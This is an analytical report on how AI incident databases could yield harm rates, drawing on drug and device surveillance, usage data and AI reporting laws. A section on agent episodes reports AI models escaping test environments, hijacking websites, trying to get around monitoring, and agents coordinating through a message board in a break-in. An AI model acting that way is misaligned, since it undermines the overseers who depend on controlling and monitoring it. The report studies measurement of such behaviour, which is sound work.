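Liver injuries from drug X are equally common in every row. In the third row, the drug has become safer overall, yet its ratio nearly doubles. In the last row, publicity about a different drug hides the signal, an effect Cutroneo and colleagues call masking.

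Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was taken off the market, reports of the same kind of muscle damage increased for related drugs. Reports can also reflect the disease being treated rather than the drug. Diabetes raises the risk of an inflamed pancreas, so diabetes drugs will attract reports of that condition whether or not they cause it.

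Cutroneo and colleagues report moderate to weak correlations between these ratios and risks measured in proper studies. They recommend using the method only as a first screen, before specialists read the individual reports. The FDA is similarly cautious, because reporting biases differ between products and change over time in unpredictable ways.

### Whether the method could work on AIID

No one seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of the AIID. The arithmetic would be easy, with AI systems in place of drugs and types of harm in place of side effects, but the database is poorly suited to it for several reasons.

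Incident counts for individual companies are small. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents for Tesla as the company operating the system, 36 for Facebook, 28 for Google and 20 for OpenAI. The FDA notes that two of the standard methods may flag different drug-event combinations when a combination has fewer than about 20 reports. OpenAI's total only just reaches that number, even before its incidents are divided by type of harm. AIID has grown a lot since then, but Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, so they can't be assigned to a company.

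AIID also combines repeated events. Drug regulators hope to receive a separate report for each patient, even when many have the same reaction. But if a chatbot harms 50 people in the same way, AIID's editors can file the later cases as variants of the first, so the count may stay at one and not show the repetition that the method is used to find.

The result also depends on which products are compared. Almost any drug could injure the liver, but AI products don't all share the same possible harms. A car can't defame anyone, for example. An analyst who compared Tesla with the rest of AIID would find a huge excess of road accidents, but this would be uninformative because chatbots and many other products can't cause them. Comparing chatbots only with other chatbots would make more sense, but the numbers would be even smaller. Press interest would still distort the result, because journalists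 look for particular pairings such as ChatGPT and suicide.

The harms would also need consistent labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared how eight language models and two experts classified ten AIID incidents. That sample is too small to settle whether the labels are reliable enough.

#### A related method for complaints

The nearest attempt for AI systems is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). It considers databases in which people report their own bad experiences with one particular system, such as a program that decides on loans, and compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. It deliberately leaves out databases like AIID.

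Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but submit 30% of the complaints about harmful advice, three times their share of users. They might be more likely to complain when harmed. If they submit at most twice as many complaints per actual harm as users in general, their risk must be at least 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times the average. This calculation requires a limit on how much the probability of reporting a harm differs between groups, but not its exact value.

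Dai and colleagues tested their approach on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to suffer more harm. The approach needs some usage data, because the analyst must know what share of users belongs to each group. But a company could publish those shares without revealing how many users it has.

### When reporting biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues assume that reporting biases stay stable and so cancel out when two periods are compared. If they do, incident counts can show the trend in total harm, but finding the trend in the harm rate still requires knowing how much use grew.

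Incident counts can sometimes show a change in risk even if we know only whether use rose or fell. Booth reports that AIID's incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, a year in which people used AI more. If reporting was stable, harm per use must have fallen. McGregor believes that incident records can show that AI is getting safer. A count could do that almost on its own only when incidents fall while use rises, and even then the inference would fail if journalists had just lost interest in the subject.

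The argument also requires the analyst to look at one kind of harm at a time. Suppose a database records 1% of AI frauds and 20% of robot accidents, and these percentages never change:

| | Frauds | Accidents | Total harms | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| Second year | 20,000 | 500 | 20,500 | 200 + 100 = 300 |

Harms nearly double while the count stays the same, because the growth is in the kind of harm that the database mostly misses. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a narrow question before they count, but it can still mislead anyone who uses AIID's yearly total.

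Reporting can change even for a single kind of harm, as it did when the federal regulator relaxed its reporting rules for minor robotaxi crashes and when AIID searched the Kosovo press.

Reporting delays also affect incident counts, and they vary by subject. Abraham and colleagues found that reports on autonomous vehicle incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event, while the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that counts for the latest months are much less complete for vehicles. Comparing recent trends in the two would therefore understate vehicle incidents relative to deepfake incidents.

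An analyst can tolerate more instability in the reporting probability when the change in incident counts is larger. Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use, mainly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. For the number of harms to have stayed the same, the reporting probability would have to have risen eightfold, which would take a 41% rise in the chance of passing each of the six filters between a harm and a database entry. All six are unlikely to have changed that much within a few years, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

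### Whether experts can read phases from sparse incidents

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistical models can't extract risk from AIID's counts, and propose that panels of experts do it instead. They borrow the idea from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts were incomplete and biased, but governments still had to act, so health agencies described the epidemic in phases such as acceleration and decline. For AI, the experts would read the incidents, add what they know about the technology and say which phase a harm has reached:

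- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion and unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

Each phase would call for a different response, from monitoring to audits and strict enforcement. But most of the phases are defined by rates. In a rapid expansion, for example, incidents increase faster than use of the system. Without usage figures, experts would have to estimate usage from experience, and the panel's verdict would be only as reliable as that estimate.

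The paper's rules, applied to incident counts without usage data, place autonomous vehicles in rapid expansion in February 2025, even though Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment had grown far faster than incidents.

#### The driverless-car exercise

To support their proposal, Abraham and colleagues returned to driverless cars, for which official collision reports had already shown the weakness of AIID's counts. They excluded incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervisors, and focused on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so incidents would rise and fall mainly with miles driven.

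They then read the reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a collision in June 2022 that marked Cruise's expansion, and the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to stop operating. They conclude that a knowledgeable person can make well-founded judgements about risk from such data.

In the exercise's favour, anyone who read AIID's entries would have learned that Cruise's cars were off the roads, which the monthly count did not show. Abraham and colleagues also worked with less information than experts would normally have, because they chose not to use companies' safety reports, which a real panel would consult.

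It is still not a fair test of expert panels. The paper describes no panel. The researchers read the incidents themselves, after they had already analysed the official collisions meant to check their reading. They assigned a phase to each period and scored the results for the automatic rules, but not for their own reading. They also assumed that cars don't become more dangerous, although a panel's main task would be to judge whether they do. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in risk.

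The match with the official record is also loose. Software found five sudden shifts in California's collision reports between January 2019 and February 2025. The two Cruise events came six months and two months after the nearest shift, and the Waymo incident was too early to check. About three-quarters of the months in that period are within six months of a shift, so dates picked at random would often have matched too.

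A better test would be to ask experts who hadn't seen the official data to name the phase for each half-year, then compare their answers with crash rates based on all the miles driven. Adding a second panel with the same expertise but no access to AIID would show whether the first panel learned anything from the incidents.

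## Which usage data would turn AI incident counts into rates?

Driverless cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. For a chatbot, a hiring program or an AI agent, an analyst has to choose a unit, and the choice can make the same harms look common or rare. AI companies hold most of the usage figures, and the ones they publish seldom fit the harms in incident databases.

### Matching harms to use

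A rate makes sense only if the numerator and the denominator cover the same systems, users, places and period. This rule is easy to break with published usage data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes messages from personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026 and leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* leaves out banned users and everyone under 18. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of how adults take up a product, but they can leave out people involved in incidents. Many of the best-known chatbot suicide cases involve teenagers, and OpenAI is likely to ban people who use ChatGPT for fraud.

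In an invented example, adults hold 900 million conversations and suffer 900 harms, while teenagers hold 100 million and suffer 600. The rate per million conversations is 1 for adults, 6 for teenagers and 1.5 for both groups combined. An analyst who divided all 1,500 harms by only the adults' 900 million conversations would get 1.67 per million, which matches none of these rates.

### Choosing the unit

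User totals are the easiest figures to find because companies often announce them. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day. That averages about 25 messages a week per user, but a user total counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who talks to the chatbot every night.

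Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes from limited evidence that individuals are probably using chatbots much more intensely than before. If each user holds twice as many conversations as last year, harm per user can double even if each conversation is no less safe. Users are still a better unit than conversations for harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, because no single conversation causes them.

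Counting conversations comes closer to measuring opportunities for harm, but conversations vary in length. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that when people wrote blog posts and articles with its AI model, Claude, the median conversation in its chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session contained a single human prompt. An analyst who counted messages would give the chat and Cowork users about 13 times as much exposure for the same kind of article. Mengesha and colleagues note that some models also behave worse as a conversation goes on.

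Agents can work for long stretches without human input, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much they do. Runs or sessions are easy to count, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But a run may last a minute or a day. If runs get longer, harm per run can rise even if the agent does no more harm per hour.

Hours of agent work avoid this problem, and at least one company already measures them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. For a specific mistake, such as paying the wrong person, the number of payments is an even better denominator, because an agent that only reads files can't make that mistake.

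For programs that screen people, the natural unit for measuring use is the decision. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and says that more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for initial screening. These figures describe the share of companies using the software, not the number of applicants whose chances the AI affected. Employers don't have to disclose when AI takes part in screening, and the companies that sell the software don't report how many people it assesses.

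### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case and describes three possible denominators for clinical AI:

- **Model outputs:** every prediction, risk score or warning the system produces, whether or not a clinician sees it
- **AI-assisted decisions:** every documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds
- **Patient encounters:** every visit or stay during which an AI system is active in any way

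The table applies them to two imaginary hospitals that treat the same number of patients and have the same number of harms.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 10 | 10 |
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harms per million decisions | 200 | 400 |
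| Harms per million encounters | 500 | 500 |

Hospital B's incident rate is half, equal to or double Hospital A's, depending on the denominator. Hospital B could have halved its rate per output, without helping any patient, by setting the software to recalculate its risk scores twice as often.

Outputs are also hard to connect to harms. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and Santoro says current hospital records don't show which one contributed to a patient's outcome. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them treats a visit in which the AI did something trivial the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Decisions fall between the two, and hospitals could count them if their electronic records marked which decisions involved AI, but most records don't.

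The number of decisions doctors make in response to a program's recommendations seems the best denominator for harm from bad advice, but it doesn't work for missed warnings. If a program fails to warn of sepsis, the doctor has no recommendation to respond to, so the case isn't counted. To calculate a rate for that error, the hospital would need to count the patients who had sepsis while the program was monitoring them.

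Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and the kind of care the patient received. Suppose 18,000 of Hospital A's encounters involve insured patients, who suffer six of the harms, and 2,000 involve uninsured patients, who suffer four. The overall rate is 5 per 10,000 encounters, but it is 3.3 for insured patients and 20 for uninsured ones. Santoro points out that even then, only a comparison with similar care given without AI could show whether the AI caused the harms.

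### What companies already publish

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish data on how people use their chatbots, mostly as shares. OpenAI gives the share of messages on each topic and ranks countries by messages per person. Anthropic now samples conversations every day. It found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

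A topic's share of conversations must be multiplied by the total number of conversations to give an exposure figure. If tax questions fall from 4% to 3% of conversations while the total doubles, the number of tax questions rises by half. The mid-2025 figure of 2.5 billion messages a day can't be used as the total for September 2026, because use may have changed a great deal in between. The published topics also describe what people want from a chatbot, such as help with writing, and often don't correspond to a particular opportunity for harm.

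Outside researchers have begun to get more access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. That is close to an exposure figure for high-stakes mistakes, though it is again a share rather than a count.

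The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to real traffic. Nobody could read those conversations to find the errors. A study of harm would have the same problem, and putting conversations in the wrong category would matter more.

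These programmes still depend on what the companies choose to release. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which analyses real AI conversations on a public platform.

#### The tools that agents use

Governments can collect some usage data without asking AI companies. For *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gathered 177,436 tools that let agents do things such as search the web, edit files or send money. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein used package downloads as a proxy for use and found that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing, grew from 27% to 65% of use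 between November 2024 and February 2026.

Downloads are a weak denominator because, as with open-weight models, one download may lead to no use or to millions of uses. An automated system may also download a package again each time it starts. The data leave out tools that run on someone else's servers, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 packages to download figures. He warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, so he focuses on trends and shares.

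The study is more useful as a sign of where new harms could occur. The number of packages that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*.

### Tens of thousands of agent episodes

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

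The total covers both tests and real use. Some of the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, and some of the attempts failed. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour could produce tens of thousands of episodes. A count of 20,000 episodes would mean a rate of 4% in 500,000 runs, which isn't very small, but 0.04% in 50 million runs.

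To turn the total into a rate, an analyst would need:

- a definition of an episode, including whether a group of agents acting together counts once or once per agent
- separate totals for tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, ordinary work inside the company and use by customers
- separate totals for failed attempts, successful ones and those that harmed someone
- the number of runs or hours in each category over the same months
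- how many of those runs anyone had searched for misbehaviour
- the model version and the tools and permissions the agents had

Calculating a rate requires the number of runs searched, which is easy to overlook. If investigators have examined a tenth of the logs, the denominator should be the number of runs in that tenth. If they divide by all the runs instead, the rate will seem to rise as they search the rest.

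Anthropic has published a rate for one kind of episode, a model trying to escape its test environment. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to in 1.5% of runs, Mills reports. But in those tests the model couldn't complete its task without escaping, so the rate is a poor guide to how often it would try in ordinary work, where it usually has a legitimate way to finish.

### Estimating how many harms go unreported

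An analyst who can't measure harms directly needs both usage data and the probability that a harm gets reported. That probability likely differs between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

#### Audits and surveys

A company could audit its logs. Suppose it has 500 million conversations in a month, draws 200,000 at random and finds eight that ended in some defined harm. That suggests 20,000 harms for the month, though chance alone could put the true figure between about 9,000 and 39,000. If a public database holds ten of that month's harms, the probability that a harm is reported there is about one in 2,000. The audit already gives the harm rate for that month, so the reporting probability is mainly useful for estimating harms in months without an audit, and only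 if reporting hasn't changed.

Surveys can cover harms that don't appear in a company's logs. If 0.5% of a random sample of adults in a country with 200 million adults say they lost money to a cloned voice last year, there were about a million victims. A database with 100 such cases has recorded one in 10,000. But people can report only what they know about, and a job applicant may not realise that a program rejected her. Surveys also miss victims who died.

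#### Comparing two databases

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing events from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used it to estimate tuberculosis cases in Portugal and the cancers that a registry had missed. The basic formula is:

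estimated total = (events in A × events in B) ÷ events in both

Suppose database A holds 60 incidents of some kind, database B holds 50, and 30 are in both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together, the databases hold 80 different incidents, so about 20 are missing from both. A contains 30 of B's 50 incidents, so A's estimated reporting probability is 60%.

This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be in the other. AIID and AIM break this assumption because both rely on the news. Suppose 1,000 harms occurred, newspapers covered 100 of them, and each database picked up its share of those 100 independently. The overlap would still be about 30 and the estimate about 100, but that would be the number of harms in the news. A's reporting probability would be 6%, not the estimated 60%. The confidence interval, roughly 84 to 115, wouldn't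 reveal the error.

Matching the entries is also difficult. In May 2024, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted 657 incidents in AIID and 905 in AIAAIC, another public database. AIAAIC also accepts controversies and organises its data differently. If the two databases had 400 events in common, the formula would give a total of about 1,490. If an analyst recognised only half of those matches, the estimate would double to about 2,970.

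Capture-recapture is more promising when the two lists come from different kinds of source, such as news stories and hospital records. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to US military personnel with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, after the 1991 Gulf War. The known cases gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the war and 0.38 for the others. Adding the estimated missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7. The correction depended heavily on the statistical model, with different models putting the number of cases among deployed personnel anywhere from 40 to 53.

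Researchers have extended the method to events of different sizes, which would suit databases where one entry can cover thousands of harms. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents no system recorded and how many people died in them. An AI version would need at least three lists of the same kind of harm, some of which don't depend on the press.

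### Measuring a rate from sampled logs

An analyst with access to logs can avoid the reporting problem by picking conversations at random, checking each one for harm and dividing the number of harms by the number of conversations checked. The numerator and denominator cover the same conversations because they come from the same sample.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) did something close to this for Claude, and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The figure measures potential for harm, and the study found lower rates when it looked for signs that harm had occurred. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of what the paper calls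 disempowerment, far above the average.

Rare harms may not appear in a sample at all, but a sample with none still sets a limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). Setting this equal to 5% gives:

np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of size n contains no harms, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 3/n. At any higher rate, more than 95% of samples that size would contain at least one harm.

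| Conversations checked, with no harm found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Harms a day that this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

Even a sample as large as those in Anthropic's pilot could therefore miss a harm that happens more than 1,000 times a day on a big service. Companies can do better by checking more conversations on risky subjects and weighting the results to match ordinary use.

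The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise every harm. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. False alarms can make the rate too high, as they can in OpenAI's estimate of conversations about suicide. People would therefore need to read the conversations that software flags, and some that it passes, to learn how many harms it misses and how many of its flags are wrong.

Agents pose another problem because their runs may not be independent. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board. If an agent that finds a way out can tell the others, 1,000 runs in a shared environment provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate ones. Seeing no escapes in the shared runs could be a single piece of luck, and the 3/n bound would then make the agents look safer than they are.

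### A minimum disclosure

A company wouldn't have to publish its logs to make rates possible. Six items would cover most of what an analyst needs.

| Item | What the company would publish | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What it counts (conversations, runs, decisions or encounters), with a definition | Comparing harms per message with harms per conversation |
| Volume | The total for each month and, if it sampled, the number checked | Mistaking more use for more danger |
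| Model version | Use and harms for each version | Blaming a new model for an old model's failures |
| Setting | Product, country, and whether it was a test or real use; for agents, their tools and independence | Treating failures in a deliberately hard test as typical |
| User group | Broad age bands, and personal or business accounts | Missing a high rate among teenagers behind a low average |
| Severity | Failed attempts, near harms and actual harms, graded by seriousness | Counting a blocked attempt the same as a death |

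A filled-in entry might list 400 million conversations between one model version and American teenagers in October, of which reviewers checked 500,000 at random and found 12 that encouraged self-harm, two of them severely. That gives a rate of 24 per million and an estimated 9,600 such conversations in the month. OpenAI's published figures on self-harm omit most of these details, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume them.

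Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that an agent's risk depends on its autonomy, where people deploy it and which tools it has, rather than on the computing power used to train the model. They also want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, and point out that developers of open-weight models often can't observe incidents. Cloud companies and app makers could each publish usage volumes for the models they run, but this would leave out people who run a model on their own computers.

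#### Privacy

A monthly total for a whole country reveals nothing about any one person, but a count for a small group might, such as teenagers in one state who suffered a severe harm. The ChatGPT study that the United Nations University summarises released results only for groups of at least 100 users. Such a rule would leave out a harm to 40 people, even though the public most needs to know about rare, severe harms. Combining several states or months would bring the group above the threshold but lose some detail.

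Checking logs for harm is more intrusive, because a person or a program has to read private conversations. Anthropic's pilot kept the text from outside researchers, and a team from Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data the researchers received. Anthropic also removed or altered some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, which would make it very hard to run every month, though a company that counts the same few harms each time would have fewer new questions to review.

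CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends that companies also build tools that let users donate their data to researchers. Donors at least consent, but they are not a random sample. People are unlikely to donate conversations they are ashamed of, so rates from donated data would probably be too low for the most sensitive harms.

#### Trade secrets

Competitors could learn from detailed usage figures which products are selling, and where. This is a fair objection to publishing daily figures by country and model, but a weaker one to publishing broad totals. OpenAI has already announced its weekly users, and Waymo publishes its miles by city. A company could also round its figures or release them a few months late without making a yearly rate much less useful.

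Companies can use random sampling to publish a harm rate without revealing their total usage. A company that finds 12 harms in 500,000 random conversations can publish both numbers without disclosing whether it handled 40 million conversations or 400 million. The public would learn the rate but not how many people were harmed, so a regulator might still need the total in confidence. The company would also be judging its own product, with an incentive to classify doubtful cases as harmless. An outside auditor could draw the sample and recheck some of the classifications without seeing the sales figures.

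## Do reporting rules ask for usage data?

The FDA once ordered manufacturers to report how many of their devices were in use. In its device-reporting rule, the FDA (1995) explained that it had struggled to judge the importance of many failures because reports did not give the number of similar devices in use. It called an understanding of failure rates "essential" for deciding how risky a device was and how to respond. The agency suspended the order before it took effect, and MAUDE still has no usage figures.

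European regulators collect sales figures for devices, though the public can't see them. The new laws and bills on AI incidents ask companies to describe what went wrong, but not how much people use the system.

### The figures the FDA asked for and gave up

Under the 1995 rule, a manufacturer would file a baseline report the first time it reported an adverse event with a particular model, and update it every year. In it, the manufacturer would give the number of devices it had made and distributed in the past 12 months, an estimate of the number currently in use, and the methods used to get these figures. The FDA could then have divided a model's adverse events by the number of devices in use.

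Under the plan, a model with no adverse events would have had no baseline report, so the FDA still couldn't have told a safe, popular device from one that nobody used. The number of staplers in hospitals also doesn't show how often surgeons fire them. Outsiders might never have seen the figures, because the rule barred the FDA from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

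According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*, the agency suspended parts of the regulation, including the requirement for distribution figures, after its staff met industry representatives to discuss their concerns. The FDA published the suspension on July 31, 1996, the day the regulation took effect. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting; Baseline Reports* (2008) attributes the suspension to doubts about whether obtaining the figures was feasible and whether they would be useful.

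At least some manufacturers could have supplied usage data. Medtronic later told researchers roughly how many EndoAnchor systems doctors had used, and Intuitive Surgical put procedure numbers in its annual reports. Estimating how many old devices remain in use is harder, because a hospital can throw one away without telling the manufacturer.

In 2008 the FDA abolished baseline reports because they largely repeated the individual reports. Two items had appeared only in the baseline reports, the device's product code and the legal basis for selling it. The FDA had already added both to the individual form, but it never added the number of devices.

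### Sales figures in European safety reports

Article 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices to include usage figures in a periodic safety update report. Throughout the device's life, this report must state the volume of sales, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, "where practicable", how often they use it. BSI, a company that certifies devices for the European market, says manufacturers of the highest-risk devices must produce a report at least once a year. The UK's *Standardised format for periodic safety update report (PSUR)* (2025) also has a section for usage figures, called "Device Exposure Information".

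The duty applies even to devices with no adverse events. It also covers many AI products, since programs that help doctors diagnose patients generally count as at least medium risk. The EU therefore already requires usage figures for one group of AI systems.

However, BSI notes that these reports are not publicly visible in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, so outside researchers can't use them to compare a manufacturer's complaints with its sales, as a certifier can. The words "where practicable" also weaken the duty for software. If a hospital buys one licence for a program that reads scans, the sales figure is one, whether the program reads 500 scans a year or 50,000.

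### Records that contain both uses and harms

Regulators can also get a denominator without asking the manufacturer, by using records that cover every patient. A device registry shows which patients received a device and what happened to them, so it includes the operations that went well along with those that didn't. The low complication rate for the Farapulse heart catheter came from a registry.

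Registries vary a great deal in quality. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) describes a review of 46 European registries of heart and joint implants. The reviewers checked each registry's public material against 33 quality items. The median heart registry reported 33% of them and the median joint registry 60%. The registries did worst on the completeness of their data and on safety and performance. If a registry loses touch with patients a year after surgery, it will miss later failures and make the device look safer than it is.

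#### Sentinel

In 2007, the FDA announced Sentinel, a system for searching existing records. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes its main source as insurance claims for more than 100 million people. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of blood thinners, took this approach with data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Pharmacy claims show who filled a prescription for each drug, and the same people's medical claims show who later had a stroke or a serious bleed. Everyone who filled a prescription counts towards the denominator, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug of causing harm.

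This is active surveillance, and it avoids two of MAUDE's problems because no one has to file a report or supply a usage figure. But claims data often lack the clinical detail needed to identify a harm accurately or adjust for differences between patients.

#### Why devices are harder to follow than drugs

A pharmacy claim identifies the exact drug by a standard code, but a claim for an operation may show that a patient received a knee implant without showing which company made it. The FDA and European regulators rely on unique device identifiers for this, which are codes that distinguish one model from another. Holtzman and Redberg report that American insurance claims and health records still don't include these identifiers consistently. Where they are missing, an analyst can calculate a failure rate for knee implants in general, but not for a specific model that may be defective.

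In 2016 the FDA's device centre created a separate system, the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST), which draws on data from hospitals and insurers. In December 2024 NEST began monitoring its first two devices, a duodenoscope (a flexible tube that doctors pass down the throat to examine the gut) and a robotic device used in gallbladder removal. A year later NEST had published no results on either. It planned to add four devices and 10 million new patients a year within five years. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the FDA had trouble getting funding for active surveillance and identifying the patients who used each device.

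That is a small start, because the FDA regulates more than 248,000 types of device, according to its *Postmarket Device Safety-Related Communications*. Meanwhile, the 51 device safety communications it issued in 2023 and 2024 drew on sources including mandatory follow-up studies, inspections and laboratory tests, as well as MAUDE reports.

Even good usage records don't show whether a device caused an adverse event. *Attribution of Adverse Events Following Coronary Stent Placement* looked at patients who had another procedure to open a heart artery within a year of receiving a stent. Only half of those procedures could reasonably be linked to the artery that held the stent, and even fewer to the exact place where the stent was put. An analyst who used only claims data and attributed every repeat procedure to the stent would get a rate about twice as high as the evidence supports.

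### What the AI rules require

The AI rules resemble MAUDE's event reports more than they resemble Article 86 or Sentinel. Driverless cars are an exception because California's 2026 rules require companies to report miles driven. The table covers the main rules and proposals for other kinds of AI.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Publication | Usage figure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
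| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | No duty to publish | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | No duty to publish | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, a security breach or loss of control | No duty to publish | No |
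| New York's RAISE Act | The same group, and members of the public may report | Much the same as in California | No duty to publish | No |
| H.R. 9333, a US bill | Anyone, voluntarily | A flaw, whether or not it caused harm | National database, with disclosure rules still to be written | No |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | An incident involving their models | Process still to be designed | None announced |
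| Federal incident practices, October 2026 | Developers, voluntarily | An AI agent crossing a control boundary, or nearly doing so | Shared with three federal agencies | No |

The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary template for governments and companies, so it doesn't require anyone to report incidents or state usage. But McGregor writes that it led to work on incident standards at two technical standards bodies, ETSI and ISO. If one of those standards included a usage field, many countries could add it to their forms without each legislature having to invent its own.

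#### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, including Article 55, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define those systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that proposal, the two articles would apply to almost no one until the postponed rules took effect.

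Reports under Article 55 go to the EU AI Office, and reports under Article 73 go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. They also object that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. Even a government official might therefore see only part of the count for a given kind of harm.

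Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets out similar monitoring for the most capable general-purpose models. Both call for companies to collect and analyse data, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither prescribes a method of analysis. A provider could comply using user complaints and test results, without ever stating how many decisions its system had made. Article 72 has no clause on sales and usage like the one in Article 86 of the device regulation, though a future guideline could add one.

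#### California and New York

Both state laws deal with catastrophe. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that New York's duties concern risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027. One reportable event is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if this leads to death or injury.

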